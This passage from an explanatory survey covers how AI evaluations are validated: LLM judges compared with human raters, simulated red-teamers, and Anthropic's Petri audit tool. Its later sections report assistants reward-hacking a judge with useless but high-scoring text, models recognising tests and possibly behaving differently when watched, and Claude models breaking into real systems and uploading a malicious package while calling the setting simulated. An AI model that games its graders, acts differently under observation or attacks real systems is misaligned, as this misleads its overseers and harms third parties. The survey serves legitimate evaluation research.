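Next, the shop subtracts a margin from each person's figure, because a slightly worse model may still be worth using if it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained raters and 20 for experts. With a margin of 10, the thresholds are 76 percent for Ana, 68 for Ben and 86 for Chloe. The model's 88 percent is above all three, but its lead over Chloe's threshold is small enough to be chance. After a significance test that adjusts for the three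 comparisons, the model beats only Ana and Ben. It passes because it needs to beat at least half of the people.

Without the margin, the model would not have beaten any of the annotators. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models in the real tests, almost all of them failed on almost every dataset with a margin below 5 points, and almost all passed with a margin above 30. The suggested margins are most lenient when a model is compared with experts, whose time is expensive, but a model's mistakes on their work often have the most serious consequences.

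With the suggested margins, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with AI models. That task is the most similar of the ten to supplying ratings for a reward model.

A model can pass validation without judging the items if most of them have the same label. In one dataset, experts rated how consistent summaries were with the original articles and gave the top score 89 percent of the time. The only model to do well was Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave most summaries the top score. A null model that gave every summary the top score would probably have passed too. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

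The shop should also look at the 12 answers on which the model disagreed with all three people. If these errors are unrelated, the shop may be able to tolerate them. But if the model accepted every answer that falsely promised a refund, an AI system trained on its judgments would learn to make such promises, however well the model judged the other 88 answers.

### When different people rate each item

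The alternative annotator test requires the same people to rate many of the same items. Large collections of ratings rarely meet this requirement, because thousands of people may contribute only a few ratings each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement.

A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items and picks three human labels for each. It calculates how much the labels agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Then it replaces one label per item with the model's and recalculates the agreement. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the rounds, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement must fall by less than 0.06 and stay above 0.34.

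Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed. Using the best of up to five prompts for each combination raised this to 95, although some of the extra passes may be luck, since each model had several attempts.

One dataset of images has known correct labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

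The test's results mean less when human agreement is low. In simulations, a model that labeled items at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement is lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, so the test would not be useful to many developers who want to replace people as a source of preferences.

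Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that the test "cannot detect errors that the LLM shares with the human annotators". In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62 percent of the time and simulated annotators 64 percent. If people sometimes mistake length for quality, a model with the same bias will agree with them more often and be more likely to pass, while a careful expert who ignores length would agree with them less. To find shared errors, developers need evidence other than opinions, such as whether a refund arrived.

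### Disagreement that carries information

The goal in both tests is agreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that when raters choose among fixed labels, the ideal annotator under their test always predicts the majority's label. That makes sense if people who disagree with the majority are mistaken, but sometimes they have noticed something the others missed.

Suppose a fifth of the people rating an assistant's reply label it offensive. They may have rated carelessly, in which case they would often answer differently if asked again. Or they may belong to a group that the reply insults, in which case they would all give the same answer again. Because the totals are the same in both cases, the developer has to record who gave each rating or ask the same people twice to tell them apart.

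A single model that always gives the majority's answer would call the reply acceptable every time and omit the objection. Adding random reversals, as Dubois and colleagues did, restores some disagreement, but not on the replies that people actually disagree about. The reversals label harmless replies offensive as often as they label offensive replies harmless, and the resulting disagreement doesn't reflect the views of any group of raters.

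Pooling human ratings loses much of this information too. If three random raters vote on the reply, a majority calls it offensive only about 10 percent of the time (3 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>3</sup>). But a developer who has kept the individual ratings can check who objected, which is impossible with a model's ratings because no actual people gave them.

Omar and colleagues tested this on DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Four models passed when the program drew from all the raters. When the team repeated the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

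Failing a test doesn't prove that a model represents a group badly, because each extra test is another chance to fail. The three failures also aren't independent, since they rest on the same people's ratings. But they do show that passing with all raters together doesn't guarantee passing for each group. In AlpacaFarm, at most 16 crowdworkers made the choices, so most groups would have had too few people to check.

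For studies that need to preserve differences of opinion, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which a model also fails if it increases agreement too much. This could change many results, since agreement was higher with the model than without it in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt.

### Assistants trained to please a judge

Recent studies have used judges directly as the source of reward, often with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge decides whether the assistant has met each criterion, such as mentioning a drug's main side effect in a medical answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on medical and scientific questions with one judge, and tested the assistants with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. The panel agreed with human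 graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

With a weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores soon leveled off. The team looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to count as met. In medicine, the whole panel rejected 39 percent of these early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The judges often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion or implied something without stating it.

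A stronger judge doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had models compare whole answers without the rubric, and the models preferred the assistant from before training, even when the stronger judge had supervised the training. The trained assistant covered more points, but its answers had become less accurate and less concise.

The judge's instructions can have a large effect too. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a trained model's answers earned an average of 0.83 out of 1. When a judge regraded them under instructions not to give credit for mere claims of correctness, the average fell to 0.42. The original scores had also become less useful for further training, because on 41 percent of the questions all eight of the model's answers had received full marks, leaving no differences in score to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore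 measures how often a judge gives tied scores as well as how accurate it is.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's high agreement with the ratings it imitated did not ensure that it trained good assistants. The study treated a large model's ratings as the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate them. On a fixed set of answers, a judge that scored without reasoning first reached an agreement of 0.90 with the large model, and one that reasoned first reached 0.86. Assistants trained with the first judge ended up with low scores from the large model, while the scores of those trained with the second kept improving.

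Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of these successful assistants. It had learned to produce text that was useless to the person asking but led the large model to rate the answer as excellent. The assistant also did very well on a public benchmark with a different judge, scoring method and set of questions. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions to include a warning about the trick, but it still gave the answers high scores.

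### Separate judges for training and testing

Many of these studies train with one judge and test with another. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a constant gap between the two judges' scores is harmless, but a gap that grows during training suggests that the assistant is learning to score well with the training judge specifically. Testing with a second judge, like testing with a held-out simulator, won't reveal a weakness that both judges share, as in the study by Liu and colleagues.

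Some judges are also checked against people only indirectly. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to talk like people and used a judge to score them. The strongest candidate judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings on two of four measures, based on 50 examples. It was also too expensive, so the researchers used a small model whose ratings resembled Claude's. The small model's agreement with people could be even lower than Claude's, and some of the trained models learned to exploit the small model.

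A judge should also be checked on the kind of answers that training produces, since its agreement with people on ordinary answers may not carry over. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) did this with 150 responses from 11 models, which three of the researchers rated without knowing the model or stage of training. The judge's agreement with two of the raters was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the third. The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used it to track changes during training but not to measure absolute harm.

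Most of this evidence compares models with other models. Statistical calibration could correct a judge's average score, but only with human ratings of the same assistant's answers. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for human comparisons of one model's answers to 805 instructions, which gave a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. For a few thousand dollars, a developer could repeat that for a dozen saved versions of an assistant. Ratings of medical answers would cost far more, because crowdworkers may overrate poor answers as easily as the judge does, so the ratings would probably have to come from experts.

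## Simulated red-teamers

A judge can only rate the answers it is given, so someone first has to get the AI system to produce bad ones. Developers increasingly use simulated red-teamers for this.

### Whom the red-teamer represents

The refund shop might worry about three kinds of people. An ordinary customer asks an honest question and gets a false promise of a refund. A dishonest customer lies about a worn jacket and tries again when the assistant refuses. A skilled fraudster will spend weeks looking for any way to get money out of the system.

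If a shop wants to know how often its AI system fails with ordinary customers, the simulated customers have to bring up each subject about as often as real ones do. A simulated liar has to behave like a typical liar, including in how many times he tries before giving up. A simulated fraudster doesn't have to resemble any real person, as long as it finds the flaws that a determined person would find.

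A pilot by NIST, the US standards agency, compared ordinary users with red-teamers on the same applications. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organizations submitted seven applications. Some testers had instructions to break an application's rules, and others simply used it to get information. NIST (2025) gives example scores for rule violations, from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk:

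| Application | People trying to break it | People using it normally | Fixed list of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.00 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 5.40 | 3.26 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 | 5.33 |

Red-teamers got higher scores than ordinary users in every case. But NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, so the table can't be used to derive a general factor for converting red-team scores into ordinary-user scores. The meal planner even did worse on a fixed list of eight cooking questions than it did with red-teamers.

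Researchers could validate a simulation of a typical misuser against records of real attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Crucible, a public site where people practice attacking AI systems. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698. These users were practicing rather than misusing a system, but a simulated misuser who always makes a thousand attempts is probably not typical.

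Expert impressions are a weaker standard to validate against. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine evaluators read conversations with simulated patients who had alcohol problems. Their average rating was 3.47 for whether a patient could pass as real, but 4.27 for whether the events in the patient's story made clinical sense. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a similar test of chatbots, says it is unclear what such patients should be compared with, because people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than in the therapy sessions clinicians are used to.

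*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes 30 simulated vulnerable users who talked to nine chatbots, and acknowledges that nobody calibrated the simulated users to real patients. Such a study can show that a chatbot handles a certain kind of conversation badly, but not how many patients have that kind of conversation.

### People and programs against the same systems

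Researchers can test a simulated skilled adversary by having people and a program attack the same systems and comparing what they break. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports such a comparison on 29 scenarios, each combining an AI agent, a defense and a harmful goal. The people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The program was an automated search guided by a language model, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

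At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 20 of them (69 percent).

This comparison favors the people, because the search ran once per scenario while up to about 500 people tried. If each of 100 people had only a 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). Of the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. The search was about as good as a committed individual and much worse than a crowd. The crowd is the more relevant standard for a system that anyone in the world can attack.

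Mulla and colleagues compare two ways in which people work, not people with simulated people, although their results seem to contradict the finding above. Crucible's records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they attacked with some automation and 47.6 percent of those they attacked by hand. The automation consisted of the users' own scripts, and more than half of the automated cases also included manual work.

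Users also chose whether to automate, and those who write scripts are probably more skilled and persistent. The study's first sorting step adds to this problem. It labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure.

Success rates don't measure whether two testers find the same flaws. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that automated methods find odd inputs that people miss, while people have found approaches that automated methods don't come up with. The best figures on overlap come from a neighboring field, testing ordinary computer systems for weaknesses. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 40 testers in 20 matched pairs, with one member of each pair able to use a language model. Both groups found 46 of the same weaknesses. The group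 with the model found another 58, and the group without it found another 16, of which 11 were high-risk or critical. The group with the model found far more in total but missed about a quarter of what the other group found (16 of 62).

Overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both groups missed. Biologists use the same formula to count fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

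total ≈ (found by the first group × found by the second) ÷ found by both.

The estimated total here is 104 × 62 ÷ 46, or about 140 flaws. The groups found 120 between them, so about 20 would remain. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the groups' successes are independent. In practice, a flaw that is hard for one group to find is usually hard for the other, so the true total is probably higher. A developer could make the same estimate with a simulated red-teamer and a few human ones.

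### What a failure count measures

If a simulated red-teamer finds no failures, the system may be safe or the tester may be weak. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), one AI agent found more problems on a university's network than nine of ten professionals did, while older agents did worse than most of the professionals. If the university had used only an older agent, it would have found fewer problems, but its network would have been no safer.

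In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated red-teamer's instructions. They adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and used them for 22,500 simulated attacks on five models. The first attempts used the simulated red-teamer's prompts unchanged and failed. The attacks worked only after the team added an existing program that refines such prompts, so a developer who had stopped earlier might have concluded that all five models were safe.

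Instructions that described the risk either very generally or very specifically led to more successes than those in between. Successes were more common when instructions gave examples of harm and less common when they defined harm explicitly. The findings about examples and definitions are less certain because they come from comparing only five original texts, which also differ in other ways. Results also depend on the judge, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent standards of harmfulness make them hard to compare.

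A developer can check for a weak tester by giving it a system that is known to be bad. Anthropic reports such a check in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In a simplified simulation of a real attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, none of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack. A ninth, which Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks, did so in 38 percent of runs. The test can therefore catch a model with that fault, although it might still miss a milder one. A test can also miss a rare fault by chance. A system that fails in 1 percent of conversations has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 of them without a failure (0.99<sup>300</sup>).

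A high count, on the other hand, is weak evidence of how often real people will meet the failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to turn 13 models against their users. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent across models. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound and not an estimate of real-world frequency, partly because participants could see more than a real attacker usually can. A few skilled participants also accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes.

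Even when the success rate per attempt is accurate, a person's chance of succeeding depends on how many times they try. A customer who just wants a refund makes no attempts. If the rate is 0.5 percent and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and someone who tries a thousand times has about a 99 percent chance.

For ordinary users, the developer needs a second number:

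failures per conversation = share of conversations in which the situation arises × failure rate in that situation.

If a simulated user gets a harmful answer 30 percent of the time in a situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations, real people will get one in about three of every million conversations. Red-teaming estimates only the failure rate within that situation, and often overestimates it, because a red-teamer pushes harder than most people would. The frequency of the situation has to come from records of real use.

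### How Petri simulates a user

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how AI models behave, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" that describes a situation, such as one in which the tested model finds private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. A second model, the auditor, acts out the situation by writing the user's messages and making up the results when the tested model tries to use software. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A third model reads the conversation and scores the tested model's behavior.

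The seeds deliberately create unusual situations, so the simulated users aren't supposed to be typical. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) applied 181 seeds with two auditors and had three judges score every conversation, which produced 1,086 scores per tested model. *Petri 2.0* describes the scores' absolute values as largely arbitrary, since they depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behavior. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave.

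The tested models often recognized these made-up situations as tests. For version 2.0, Anthropic therefore rewrote the seeds and added a program that checks each of the auditor's messages and has the auditor replace any that seem implausible. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47 percent in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. The drop was 37 percent with the program alone and 22 percent with the new seeds alone.

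But several models' failure scores for taking drastic action without being asked also fell, even though no model had become safer. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations and found that the scores probably fell because the new scenarios placed the opportunity to misbehave later and among more routine material, where some models missed it.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so its statements about being tested are an incomplete measure of realism. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead paired each Petri conversation with a real one and had a language model pick out the test. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which that model chose wrongly, which would be 50 percent if the conversations were indistinguishable. On programming tasks, Petri's rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent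 when the auditor could draw on real code, real tools and real products' standing instructions.

Fifty percent is too high a ceiling for some scenarios, because the judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. In a scenario where a model learned that it would be shut down, the rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the seed as well raised it to only 19 percent. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes the same problem in ordinary chats. More realistic messages didn't make whole conversations convincing, because the story's structure and harmful premise still showed that it was a test. A fairer ceiling would be the rate at which the judge accepts real conversations on equally harmful subjects as genuine.

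Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the tested model so that researchers can adjust each one independently. An add-on called Dish runs the tested model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in actual use. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The handover provides some of the independence that Sargent recommends for validation, though AI companies can still run the tool on their own models.

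### When the tested model recognizes the simulation

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined represent test prompts differently from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier can identify the test prompt from a model's internal activity more than 70 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

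The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the tested model appeared to recognize the evaluation. But the same paper cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Kissane and colleagues likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in more realistic programming tests as in less realistic ones.

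If recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, it can distort the results considerably. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the conversations it identifies as tests and 10 percent of the rest. If it identifies 80 percent of test conversations, the measured rate is 3.6 percent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10). If a more realistic version of the test halves recognition to 40 percent, the measured rate rises to 6.8 percent, although the model is the same. Developers can check for this distortion by running the same scenarios at several levels of realism, as long as the opportunity to misbehave stays equally visible.

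Models can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the session were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When Anthropic replayed the session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

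Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how severe this behavior could be, and none of them combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test with its in-house version of Petri and run it 150 times per model. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in actual use, and it warns that the auditor actively tries to bring out misbehavior, so the 82 percent figure doesn't predict how often Mythos 5 would cause severe harm in actual use. Mythos 5 did worst of the three models, which fits the real incidents, but this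 is weak evidence for the test's validity because Anthropic modeled the test on those incidents.
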